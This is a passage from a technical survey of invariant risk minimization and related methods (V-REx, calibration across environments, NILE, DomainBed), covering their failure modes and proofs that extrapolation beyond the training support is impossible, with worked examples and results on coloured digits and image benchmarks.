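If some of A's photographs carry B's mark and the other way round, the exact constraint fails, because the same output now has slightly different meanings in the two cameras. The penalty, however, stays small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong marks in each camera, and let the background predictor output the probabilities that are right for the pooled data, with log-odds $s_A$ and $s_B$ for a green background under the two marks. The IRMv1 gradient then has absolute value

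$$0.1\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(s_A+s_B)$$

in both cameras, with opposite signs. With 1% of marks wrong, its square is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 12,000 for shape alone to have the lower objective value. With uninformative marks ($\varepsilon=1/2$), a $\lambda$ of about 19 is enough.

An input can also reveal its environment without a separate object in the image as a mark. Suppose two Gaussian environments have 1,000 environmental dimensions, short means, and variances 1 and 1.5. Their distributions overlap everywhere, but the squared length of $z_e$ is about $1{,}000\pm45$ in the first and $1{,}500\pm67$ in the second. A threshold at 1,200 therefore identifies the environment with fewer than one error in 10,000 inputs.

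### Making the risks equal as well

V-REx does penalize the background predictor, because its risks of 0.325 and 0.500 differ. Their variance is 0.0077, so the shape-only predictor has the lower V-REx objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.5. But a predictor with a featurizer that can identify the camera can equalize the risks by doing worse on camera A.

One way is to be underconfident there, and output 0.64 instead of 0.9 for a green background. This raises A's log loss to 0.50, but IRM detects it, since 90% of the photographs with that output show cows. A better way is to flip the background cue in 12.5% of A's photographs. The cue then indicates the right animal in

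$$0.9\times0.875+0.1\times0.125=0.8$$

of them, as it does in camera B. The featurizer can output 0.8 or 0.2 in both cameras, and the log loss is 0.500 in both. Now the cameras share every output and each output has the same meaning in both, so this predictor satisfies the IRM constraint even where there is something to compare. To decide which photographs to flip, the featurizer needs some detail that is unrelated to the animal and the background, such as noise in a few pixels. It could also read A's backgrounds from a small patch that is right less often.

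In the table, camera C leaves the same mark as camera A.

| Cues used | Log loss, A | Log loss, B | IRM penalty | V-REx penalty | Error on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.562 | zero | zero | 25% |
| Background, no mark | 0.336 | 0.509 | positive | positive | 90% |
| Background and mark | 0.325 | 0.500 | zero | positive | 90% |
| Background and mark, with flips | 0.500 | 0.500 | zero | zero | 80% |
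| Shape, background and mark (ERM) | 0.277 | 0.415 | zero | positive | 90% |
| Shape, background and mark, with flips | 0.415 | 0.415 | zero | zero | 80% |

With the flips, the joint distribution of output and label is identical for the two cameras. The predictor therefore passes every criterion that depends only on these distributions, and its lower log loss then ranks it above the shape predictor. One such criterion is the remedy proposed by Guo and colleagues, which penalizes differences across environments in the distribution of features given the label. That penalty does reject both a featurizer that outputs the environment's name and the unflipped background predictor.

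At a finite $\lambda$, minimizing the V-REx objective requires only part of the flipping. Let $g$ be the gap between the two risks. With B's risk fixed at 0.500, the objective for the background predictor is $0.500-g/2+\lambda g^2/4$, which is lowest at $g=1/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 5.7. This minimum is always below 0.500, so the shape predictor never has the lower objective. The example shows only that the two penalties together do not exclude such a predictor. A network trained with the V-REx penalty alone would more likely become underconfident on camera A than learn to flip anything.

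Equal risks are an unreliable sign of stability. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, study data in which some shapes are harder to label than others and their proportions differ between environments. This difference alone gives a predictor that uses only shape unequal risks. On a simplified set of coloured digits, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for the digit and 0.0004 for the colour, so it favoured colour, the wrong feature.

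Wong and colleagues therefore reweight the examples by the density of the stable features before comparing risks. In the camera example, both cameras have the same mixture of shapes, so the correct weights are constant and the flipped predictor also passes this comparison. In practice, the method has to learn the features and their densities together. If the learned features include the mark, the cameras no longer overlap and the weighted risks are all zero, leaving only the ERM term. Wong and colleagues say that invariant learning in general requires overlap, and add a term to their loss that encourages it.

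### Covariate shift, real and formal

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments, but the probability of the label given the full input does not. The marked cameras formally meet this condition. Only camera A can produce a photograph with A's mark, so a photograph with that mark and a green background shows a cow with probability 0.9 in every environment that can produce it.

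*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under covariate shift and squared loss, ERM and a version of IRM with a small tolerance both converge to $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$. The theorem assumes that every environment, including those at test, can produce every input, so it does not cover the marked cameras. In the limit of infinite data, though, the two solutions coincide without that assumption, provided the environments agree on the label probability at every input they share. The proof above applies unchanged with $h(x)$ equal to that probability.

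When the environments overlap so that each can produce every input, the training data determine $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$ everywhere, and this is the correct prediction in any new environment with the same label rule. The paper proves that it then also minimizes the worst-case risk. With marked cameras, the training data determine it only for photographs with the old marks. A new camera can reuse an old mark and break the label rule, or have a new mark that the training data contain no information about.

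The equivalence is harmless on familiar inputs when the stable features determine the label. If an annotator labels each photograph by looking only at the animal, and the animal is always recognizable, then $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$ is the annotator's answer, and the background adds nothing to it, whether marked or not. The construction gains from the background only when the stable features don't fully determine the label, as with shape at 75% accuracy.

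### Calibration in every environment

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 are positive. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose calibration in every training environment as a measurable sign that a classifier will work in new ones. If a diagnostic model gives many patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something unstable.

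They prove that calibration in every environment is nearly the same requirement as the IRM constraint with an unrestricted classifier. A predictor that is calibrated in every environment satisfies the constraint. Conversely, if a predictor's outputs have the same meaning in every environment, they can be relabeled to be calibrated everywhere without increasing the squared error in any environment. Calibration is also stricter than the IRMv1 penalty, and it excludes the two-bit predictor that satisfies IRMv1's single equation per environment.

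It does not exclude $h$, because the first step of the proof above, $\mathbb E_e[Y\mid h(X)=t]=t$, is the definition of calibration in environment $e$. In the hospital example, a model that recognizes the hospital would output 0.85 for the first group and 0.95 for the second, and nothing would look suspicious. Wald and colleagues define a representation as containing a spurious correlation if the label still depends on the environment once the representation is known. By this definition, an image that reveals its environment contains no spurious correlation, since the environment adds no information beyond what the image already shows.

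Wald and colleagues prove their guarantees for linear predictors. In a Gaussian model close to that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a linear classifier that is calibrated in more than $2d_e$ environments in general position must give the environmental features zero weight. A linear classifier also could not implement the camera construction, because it gives the background one fixed weight and a mark can only add a constant to the log-odds. To weight the background more heavily in camera A than in camera B, the predictor has to multiply the two cues.

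Wald and colleagues call their theory a motivation rather than a full justification, and consider it plausible that failure cases exist. Their experiments are still encouraging. On microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, fine-tuning an ERM network for calibration in each training hospital raised its accuracy in an unseen hospital from 67% to 76%. Good calibration across environments may well be useful evidence about a network that hasn't learned to distinguish those environments.

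Fairness research calls the same condition the "sufficiency rule" and applies it to groups of people instead of environments. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024) point out the connection to IRM in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*. They illustrate the rule with a widely used health care algorithm that broke it, since Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A predictor that recognized each patient's group and gave the correct probability would satisfy the rule, and this is what the rule requires if the groups and their label rules stay the same. IRM uses the condition as evidence about environments that are not in the data, and a predictor that recognizes its environment is useless for this purpose.

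### Where the two constructions fail

Camera C with A's mark corresponds to the mirror image $-\mu_1$ of a training environment. Every combination of mark, shape and background in its photographs also occurs in training, but in different proportions. The Rosenfeld construction would classify these photographs by shape and get 25% of them wrong, while the predictor that reads the mark gets 90% wrong. On backgrounds that no training environment can produce, the Rosenfeld construction follows ERM, but the formula for $h$ gives no output.

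They also differ in how easily a training algorithm or an auditor can find them. The Rosenfeld construction's advantage doesn't show up in any realistic sample, but the background predictor's advantage over shape, 0.15 in log loss, shows up in a few hundred photographs, so gradient descent can lower the training loss by learning it. An auditor who can recognize the two cues doesn't need unusual inputs either, because the predictions change with the background among held-out photographs from camera A with the same shape.

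## Regression outside the support: a limit on every method

The failures described so far come from weaknesses of particular training objectives, so a better objective might avoid them. But no objective can solve certain regression problems on inputs outside the training support. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* for problems where the rule connecting inputs and labels can be any continuous function.

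### A causal model and a set of interventions

Their model of the training data has a hidden variable $H$, inputs $X$ and a real-valued label $Y$:

$$X := h(H,\varepsilon_X),\qquad Y := \rho(X)+\xi.$$

The causal function $\rho$ describes how the inputs produce the label. The noise $\xi$ has mean zero but may depend on $H$, so it can be correlated with $X$. When it is, the best prediction on the training data, $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, differs from $\rho(x)$. Another observed variable, $A$, can influence $X$ and can also indicate which environment an example came from.

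A test environment arises from an intervention, which replaces the equation for $X$ and leaves the rule and the noise alone. The aim is to find a predictor $g$ with the smallest worst-case squared error over a given set $\mathcal I$ of interventions:

$$\min_g\ \sup_{i\in\mathcal I}\ \mathbb E_i\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big].$$

The equations don't have to describe the true causal order, as long as they reproduce the training and test distributions. For example, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ in the small regression by Arjovsky and colleagues, but the regression still fits the model if $H$ is the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$ is written as $X_1+H$ plus noise.

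The causal function is worst-case optimal if at least one intervention makes $X$ independent of $H$. Under that intervention, the error of $g$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+\mathbb E_i[(\rho(X)-g(X))^2]$, which is at least $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. The causal function's error is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ under every intervention.

The learner has access only to the training distribution, and several models can produce that distribution. Christiansen and colleagues say that a problem admits "distribution generalization" if, for any tolerance, there is a single predictor whose worst-case error is within that tolerance of the best achievable in each of these models.

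This can fail even inside the training support. In one of their examples, the intervention sets $X$ to a multiple of $H$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ then depends on the scale of $H$, and the training data contain no information about that scale. To exclude such cases, they define a set of interventions as "well-behaved" if either at least one of them makes $X$ independent of $H$, or $H$ influences $X$ under all of them only through the same term as in training. Adding a constant to $X$ is an intervention of the second kind.

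### The impossibility result

Suppose $\rho$ can be any continuous function on $\mathbb R^d$, and a well-behaved set of interventions moves $X$ into a region outside the training support that contains an open ball. Then for every continuous predictor $g$ and every number $c>0$, there is a model with the same training distribution in which the worst-case error of $g$ exceeds the best possible by at least $c$. This holds even if the training data determine $\rho$ perfectly on the support.

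The proof changes the rule only where there are no training data. Some intervention puts $X$, with a probability $b>0$, into an open set $B$ at a positive distance from the support. Let $\tilde\rho$ equal $\rho$ outside the new region and $g+\gamma$ on $B$, with a continuous transition in between. No training input lies where the two rules differ, so both give the same training distribution. Write $v$ for the variance of $\xi$. If $\tilde\rho$ is the true rule, predicting with $\tilde\rho$ has error $v$ under every intervention, so the best worst-case error is at most $v$. The error of $g$ is at least

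$$\mathbb E_i\big[(\gamma+\xi)^2\,\mathbf 1\{X\in B\}\big]\ \ge\ \gamma^2b-2\gamma\sqrt{vb},$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Choosing $\gamma=(\sqrt{2v+c}+\sqrt v)/\sqrt b$ makes the right-hand side equal to $v+c$.

Any method, including IRM, V-REx and robust optimization, receives the same data under $\rho$ and $\tilde\rho$, so it returns the same predictor $g$ in both cases. Even unlimited data would not help, and more environments help only by extending the support.

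### A one-variable example

Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ in one training environment and on $[1,2]$ in the other, and let $Y=X+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ is independent of $X$ and has variance 0.04. With enough data, ERM finds the correct rule on $[0,2]$. The predictor $g(x)=x$ has the same risk in both environments and predicts the expected label at every training input, so it passes the tests of IRM and V-REx.

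At test, $X$ is uniform on $[3,4]$. The rule might continue along the same line, stay at 2, or follow one of

$$\rho_\pm(x)=x\pm10\min([x-2]_+,\,1),$$

which bend away from the line after $x=2$ and run parallel to it from $x=3$. All four rules are continuous and agree on $[0,2]$. The table gives the mean squared test error of two natural predictors.

| True rule on $[3,4]$ | Predictor that continues the line | Predictor that stays at 2 |
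|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.04 |
| $x+10$ | 100.04 | 132.37 |
| $x-10$ | 100.04 | 72.37 |

No predictor does well under both of the last two rules. At any test input, the squared distances from a prediction $g(x)$ to $x+10$ and to $x-10$ average $(g(x)-x)^2+100$. So every predictor has an error of at least 100.04 under at least one of the two rules, and replacing 10 with 1,000 raises this bound to more than a million.

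The predictor that stays at 2 resembles a neural network with tanh or sigmoid units. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that such a network with one input and one output approaches a constant far from the training interval. They call extrapolation ill-posed in general and propose combining subnetworks of different depths. The combined network lowered the mean squared extrapolation error on a sine from 1.17 to 0.08, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a hyperbolic tangent, which levels off as the standard network does.

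### Bounded slopes and straight continuations

Suppose the slope of $\rho$ never exceeds a known number $K$, and no test input is further than $\delta$ from the training support. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if every intervention makes $X$ independent of $H$, any predictor that matches $\rho$ on the support and obeys the same slope limit has a worst-case error within $4\delta^2K^2$ of the best possible. If only some interventions do, the bound increases by $4\delta K\sqrt{v}$.

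In the example, suppose $K=2$ and the intervention sets $X$ to 4, so $\delta=2$. The rule equals 2 at $x=2$, so its value at 4 lies between $-2$ and 6. Two permitted rules can differ there by as much as 8, which gives the bound of $8^2=64$. A predictor that stays at 2, the middle of this range, is wrong by at most 4. In general, choosing the midpoint reduces the bound to $\delta^2K^2$, a small improvement that is not in the paper. With either bound, a slope limit helps only near the data. The published bound is below the noise variance of 0.04 only within 0.05 of the training interval.

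Extrapolating further requires a class of functions in which any two that agree on the training support agree everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this is sufficient for well-behaved interventions of any strength if the training data determine $\rho$ on the support. Polynomials of a fixed degree normally satisfy the condition, and differentiable functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support do too. Under the straight-line assumption, the rule in the example must be $\rho(x)=x$.

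Their method NILE makes this assumption. It fits a smooth curve within the range of the data and extends it linearly at both ends. It removes the influence of $H$ by using $A$ as an instrument, a variable that shifts $X$ but is independent of $H$. In simulations with 200 data points and a hidden variable, NILE performed much better outside the training range than a method that makes no assumption about extrapolation, and slightly worse inside it. Christiansen and colleagues drew the true functions from a class that extends linearly, so the simulations measure the benefit of the assumption when it is correct.

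### An unknowable rule and an unselected one

In the one-variable example, the cause of the label takes new values, and the training data contain no information about how it affects the label at those values. In Theorem 6.1, only the background takes new values, so the invariant rule still holds and the optimal invariant predictor keeps its error rate of 2.3%. If the learner could observe $z_c$ and $z_e$ directly, it could check which features have a stable relation to the label and drop the rest. Another method could select the resulting predictor, although the IRM objective does not.

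The learner observes only $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, though, and if $f$ is unknown and can be any injective map, the rule is unknowable in this case too. The following argument is in neither paper. Take the version of the Gaussian model in which every training background lies in the covered region $\mathcal B$, and define

$$f'(z_c,z_e)=\begin{cases}f(z_c,z_e)&\text{if } z_e\in\mathcal B,\\ f(-z_c,z_e)&\text{if } z_e\notin\mathcal B.\end{cases}$$

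This map is also injective and gives the same training data. With balanced labels, a distant test environment with background mean $\mu'$ under $f$ and one with mean $-\mu'$ under $f'$ produce the same inputs with opposite labels, apart from the few points in $\mathcal B$. The error rates of any predictor in the two environments therefore add up to 1. Under either map, some predictor has an error rate of 2.3%, but no predictor does better than 50% under both. In the photographs, $f'$ would mean that a camel on an unfamiliar background looks exactly like a cow. With two invariant features, $f'$ can avoid the jump at the edge of $\mathcal B$ by rotating $z_c$ gradually by 180 degrees as the background moves away.

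We don't expect photographs to behave like this, because we know things about $f$ that are not in the training data. A better objective can therefore repair the failure in Theorem 6.1 only if it is combined with some restriction on $f$.

### Classification and the overlap of invariant features

The same obstacle exists in classification, even when everything is linear. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies labels that are determined by which side of a hyperplane the invariant features lie on, then flipped at random with probability $q<1/2$. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of invariant and environmental features. If the invariant features in training are bounded and lie some distance from the hyperplane, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the optimal error rate $q$ in every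 new environment.

For example, suppose there are two invariant features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that in training $z_1$ is either 1 or $-1$ and $z_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The rules "sign of $z_1$" and "sign of $z_1-z_2/2$" then give the same labels on all training data but disagree at $(1,4)$. In an environment that produces only this point, a predictor with error rate $q$ under one rule has error rate $1-q$ under the other.

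Linear regression does not have this problem, because the values of a linear function on a region of full dimension determine it everywhere. A class label gives only the side of the hyperplane on which a point lies, so different hyperplanes can fit the same training labels. Ahuja and colleagues therefore require support overlap for the invariant features: every value they take at test must lie in the support of some training environment. The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues satisfies this requirement because $z_c$ has the same distribution in every environment.

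Overlap of the invariant features makes a good predictor possible, but IRM may still not find it. In an example from the same paper, the label equals a bit $X_1$, and a second bit $X_2$ agrees with it more often than not in every training environment. Predicting 1 when $X_1+X_2/2\ge0.75$ is correct for all four combinations of bits, so it satisfies the IRM constraint for the error rate in any number of environments. If $X_2$ is $-1$ at test, the predictor wrongly predicts 0 when $X_1=1$. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, ERM and IRM both succeed when the joint support of all features overlaps, and both fail when the environmental features leave their training support.

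This failure can be remedied because a correct rule on $X_1$ is available and the method only fails to select it. Ahuja and colleagues prefer accurate predictors whose output has low entropy, and in practice they penalize the variance of the output. On a linear benchmark of this type with three environments, the error rates were 42% for ERM and 45% for IRM, and practically zero when they added the penalty to either method. No such preference can help with the tilted hyperplane, where the training data do not determine which rule is correct.

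### Nearly equal candidates and limited data

In practice, two candidate rules may differ slightly on the training data, so that enough data would separate them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how much is enough. Let the two rules differ by $\varepsilon_W$ in root mean square over the training window, and let the learner have $n$ points with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any way of choosing between the rules, the probability of choosing correctly is, under at least one of them, no higher than

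$$\Phi_{\mathcal N}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi_{\mathcal N}$ is the standard normal distribution function. Cross-validation on the training window is one such way of choosing. When the rules agree exactly, as in the proof by Christiansen and colleagues, the bound is one half for every $n$.

The main example compares $\sin x$ with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9 on $[-\pi,\pi]$. The two differ there by at most 0.007, and by about 0.00145 in root mean square if the inputs are spread evenly. At $x=3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. With 1,000 points and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bound on the probability of identifying the right function is 59%, and it reaches 97.7% only at about 76,000 points.

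Aguilar and colleagues also trained the same network on noiseless values of $\sin x$ with two forms of input. Given $x$ itself, the network had a relative error of 0.3% on the training window and 156% on $[\pi,3\pi]$. Given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, it had an error of 0.3% on both intervals. But the second network's error outside the window was 99.8% when measured against the polynomial, so the choice of inputs determined which continuation the network learned.

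Observations just beyond the window distinguish candidates much faster. In the one-variable example, the rules $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ differ by 2 at $x=2.1$, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so one label there is practically enough to tell them apart. That label does not determine the rule at $x=4$, because other continuous rules agree up to 2.1 and diverge afterwards.

### Guarantees over many domains

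*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting without noise or probability. The learner sees all the correct labels on a finite region of inputs. The region grows at each level, and the levels together cover an infinite set. The learner has to recover a function with values 0 and 1 on the whole set, as when a model trained on five-digit addition has to add numbers of any length. If the order of the regions is fixed and the class of possible functions is finite, a single level is enough to identify any function in the class. In a countable class, each function can also be identified at some finite level, but that level may differ between functions.

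No guarantee is possible for any class with more than two functions if one has to name the level without knowing the order in which inputs are revealed. At each input, at least two of any three functions agree, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If those inputs are revealed first, the learner cannot tell the pair apart at whatever level one has named. Restricting the class is therefore not enough alone. The condition used by Christiansen and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns the class and the training support together.

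A less demanding goal is to succeed on most new domains instead of all. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) assumes that training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains. Its predictors output sets of labels, and a predictor succeeds in a domain if its sets contain the true label often enough for every class. Ideally, uniform convergence would hold, meaning that with enough training domains, every predictor in the hypothesis class would succeed on about the same share of training domains as of new domains.

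If the domains are unrestricted, success on the training domains is not enough evidence that a linear predictor with at least two input features will succeed on new ones. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that there are arbitrarily large collections of domains in which, for every subset, some such predictor fails on exactly that subset. With 1,000 such domains, 100 of them used for training, some predictor succeeds on those 100 and fails on the other 900. This does not rule out every method, since a predictor that always outputs all the labels succeeds everywhere, although it is useless.

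Uniform convergence holds again when the inputs are Gaussian given the label and, for each label, the covariance matrices differ between domains only by a scalar factor. With high probability, a linear predictor that succeeds on all the training domains then fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new domains. However, the number of training domains required grows as $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. For two labels, 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 40,000 domains, ignoring its constant factor.

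## What trained networks do

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that there is a predictor that ignores the background near the training data and uses it elsewhere. They do not show that training a network produces such a predictor, and they did not test whether it does. The only experiment they report is the linear simulation.

Training could plausibly reduce a network's reliance on the background everywhere or only near the training data. Suppose the network first learns to use the background on all inputs, because that lowers the loss fastest, and the invariance penalty, which is computed only on training inputs, then discourages this. Training can shrink the weights on background features, which reduces the background's influence everywhere. It can also add units that cancel that influence near the training data but leave it intact elsewhere. Weight decay probably favours shrinking,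 since cancelling takes extra weights, but neither the theorem nor the objective determines which happens.

### Coloured digits

The best-known experiment on IRM is Colored MNIST, the red and green digits on which Krueger and colleagues later tested V-REx. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image according to its final label, with the wrong colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does. They trained small fully connected networks and obtained these accuracies:

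| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy was slightly above 85%, the most that any rule based on digit and colour can reach on average, so the network must have memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was much lower, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the network trained without colour.

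This is good evidence that IRM can make a nonlinear network rely less on an unstable feature. But the test uses the same kinds of images as training, only in different proportions. About 15% of the training images have the wrong colour for their label, compared with 90% of the test images. The Rosenfeld construction would treat every test image as familiar and classify it by its digit, with 75% accuracy. A network that switches to a different rule on unfamiliar inputs would therefore pass this test as easily as one that doesn't. Testing on digits in a colour absent from training, such as blue, might have revealed a difference.

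The training environments cover all the test inputs, and ERM still gets most of them wrong. This qualifies the claim by Rosenfeld and colleagues that coverage makes ERM or robust optimization sufficient. Robust optimization would also fail, because it selects the best predictor for the harder training environment, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and the digit 75%. When the two disagree, that predictor uses colour, which is right for only 10% of the test images. The guarantee for robust optimization doesn't apply here, because it covers only mixtures of the training environments, in which colour is wrong 10% to 20% of the time.

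A small model explains when ERM makes this mistake. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, studies linear classifiers with two inputs of $\pm1$, one invariant and one unstable. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation of the invariant input with the label, and $\bar\rho$ the average training correlation of the unstable one. Li proves that logistic regression with weight decay follows the unstable input alone as soon as $\bar\rho>\gamma$. If its correlation at test is $\rho_{\text{test}}$, the error rate then exceeds that of the invariant rule by

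$$\frac{\gamma-\rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

The coloured digits correspond to $\gamma=0.5$, $\bar\rho=0.7$ and $\rho_{\text{test}}=-0.8$. The formula gives 65 percentage points, the difference between 75% and 10%. By Li's bound for a choice between just the two rules, 1,000 images are enough for training to select colour with a probability above 99%.

The same trained classifier would beat the digit rule in any test environment where colour still agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. Li also shows that if the invariant input predicts the label perfectly, the classifier gives some weight to the unstable input but makes no errors because of it. The 25% label noise is therefore important to the experiment. These failures all occur under ERM and inside the training support, because with two binary inputs and noise in both, all four possible combinations occur in training.

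### Holding a good solution in place

To test whether a network fails because the penalty is weak or because the optimization is difficult, one can start training at the desired solution and see whether the network stays there. For the coloured digits, a calculation that assumes infinite data gives the expected result.

Write the digit's class and the colour as $z$ and $s$, both $\pm1$, and let the log-odds be $az+bs$. The digit rule has $a=\ln3\approx1.10$ and $b=0$. At that point the IRMv1 penalty is zero, and because it is a square, its slope is zero as well. The risk does have a slope: increasing $b$ slightly lowers the average log loss at a rate of 0.26. So for any finite $\lambda$, some use of colour lowers the objective. Expanding the objective around the digit rule, with $a$ free to adjust, gives a minimum at

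$$b\approx\frac{177}{\lambda}$$

when $\lambda$ is large. With $\lambda=10{,}000$ this is 0.018, far too small to change any decision, since colour prevails only when $b$ exceeds $a$. The loophole that Kamath and colleagues found in IRMv1 does not open at these percentages either. For logistic loss, the only log-odds of this form with exactly zero penalty are those of the digit rule and the constant zero. With unlimited data and a large $\lambda$, then, the penalty should hold the digit rule almost exactly in place.

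Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive the same kind of behaviour for a whole class of penalties. They write the weight on a feature as a product of two trained parameters, as in a small two-layer network, and expand the objective for small values of both. Some penalties, such as one that matches the average features across environments, are quadratic in these parameters and remove an unstable feature completely at a finite strength. The leading term of the IRM penalty is of fourth order. For an idealized penalty of that order, the remaining weight is

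$$|\beta|=\frac{|a|-\mu}{m+\lambda\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the correlation between feature and label, $\mu$ the weight decay strength, $m$ the curvature of the training loss, and $\gamma$ now measures how much the feature varies between environments. The formula applies when $|a|>\mu$. Cutting the weight to a tenth requires $\lambda\gamma=9m$, and no finite $\lambda$ cuts it to zero. IRM also has higher-order terms, which can make the weight fall unevenly as $\lambda$ grows.

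Wang and colleagues found the predicted patterns in simulations, including some with ReLU networks. With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable features at lower strengths than with 8,192. A network with a leftover weight uses the unstable feature a little on ordinary inputs, unlike a network with a hidden switch. The experiments don't rule out that a switch is also present, because they measure reliance by the average size of the derivative of the output with respect to the feature. For the Rosenfeld construction, this derivative is zero on familiar inputs.

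In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) began from a good starting point, a network that had learned only the digit, and continued training it on the coloured digits with six methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx. The penalties did not reliably keep the network relying on the digit alone. The researchers argue that such penalties tend to be either too strong to optimize from an ordinary starting point or too weak to achieve their purpose. All six methods did better when they started from a network that already represented a wide range of useful features.

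The contrast with the infinite-data calculation suggests that the finite sample partly caused the drift, since a large network can also reach a small penalty by memorizing the training labels. Penalties that were too weak could have contributed. A hidden switch can't explain it, because accuracy on the coloured digits depends only on familiar inputs.

Yoshida and Slavakis, in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a bound that makes the role of the training loss precise. Fix the featurizer $\Phi$, multiply its output by a number $w$, and let $R(w)$ be the resulting risk in one environment. Suppose the slope $R'$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. A step of length $|R'(w)|/L$ downhill then lowers the risk by at least $R'(w)^2/(2L)$. Since the risk cannot fall below zero,

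$$R'(w)^2\ \le\ 2L\,R(w)\ \le\ 2L\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the summed training loss. The left-hand side at $w=1$ is the IRMv1 penalty, so a predictor that fits the training data well enough has a small penalty whatever features it uses.

For logistic loss, $L$ is a quarter of the average squared log-odds. If a network gives every training example the correct label with log-odds of size 10, its log loss is 0.000045 and its penalty is about $2\times10^{-7}$. When the labels are noisy and the network has not memorized them, the bound is too loose to be of much use. For the best rule based on digit and colour, the bound is about 2, whereas the actual penalty is 0.003.

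Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the problem to training environments that are too similar. Their theorem doesn't support this, since it holds for any environments with a low loss, but one of their experiments does. They trained a linear regression on five causes and five effects of the label, with a different noise level in each environment. As the two training noise levels moved closer together, from 0.2 and 2 to 0.2 and 0.6, IRMv1's error on the weights of the effects rose from 0.21 to 0.69. With five environments at levels between 0.1 and 0.5, the error was 0.57, so adding environments within a narrow range did not solve the problem. This failure can't involve a hidden switch because a linear model applies the same ten weights to every input.

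### Photographs in new styles

Collections of photographs and drawings from several sources can be used to test whether networks that pass an invariance penalty in training fail on unfamiliar inputs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares methods under the same conditions on seven image collections, using a test bed called DomainBed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and the other specialized methods showed no clear advantage over carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM).

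They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. This rule can decide the outcome on the coloured digits. On held-out data from the training environments, a classifier based on colour is right 85% of the time and one based on the digit 75%, so selecting settings by this accuracy favours colour. Selecting by accuracy in the test environment favours the digit, but uses information that would not be available in a real application.

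In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on two coloured data sets with reversed correlations and on two collections, PACS and VLCS, that test it on new kinds of images. In PACS, the network learns from cartoons, photographs and sketches and then classifies paintings. In VLCS, it learns from three collections of photographs and then classifies a fourth. The table gives test accuracies, including those for the variant of their extrapolated penalty that has a variance term.

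| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Variant with variance term | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

On the coloured data sets, where a correlation reverses among familiar inputs, IRMv1 is 40 points better than ERM on average. On PACS and VLCS, which test on unfamiliar images, ERM is better by a quarter of a point on average, with only three training runs per method. Yoshida and Slavakis used different procedures for the two groups, though. For the coloured data sets, they chose models with validation data from the test environment and set $\lambda$ to a million. For PACS and VLCS, they used validation data from the training environments and set $\lambda$ to 1.

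On the coloured digits, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero during the last 50 epochs, but its test accuracy stayed below that of the new variants. Yoshida and Slavakis interpret this as overfitting to the training environments. Since the test images are similar in kind to the training images, this is another failure inside the support of the training distribution.

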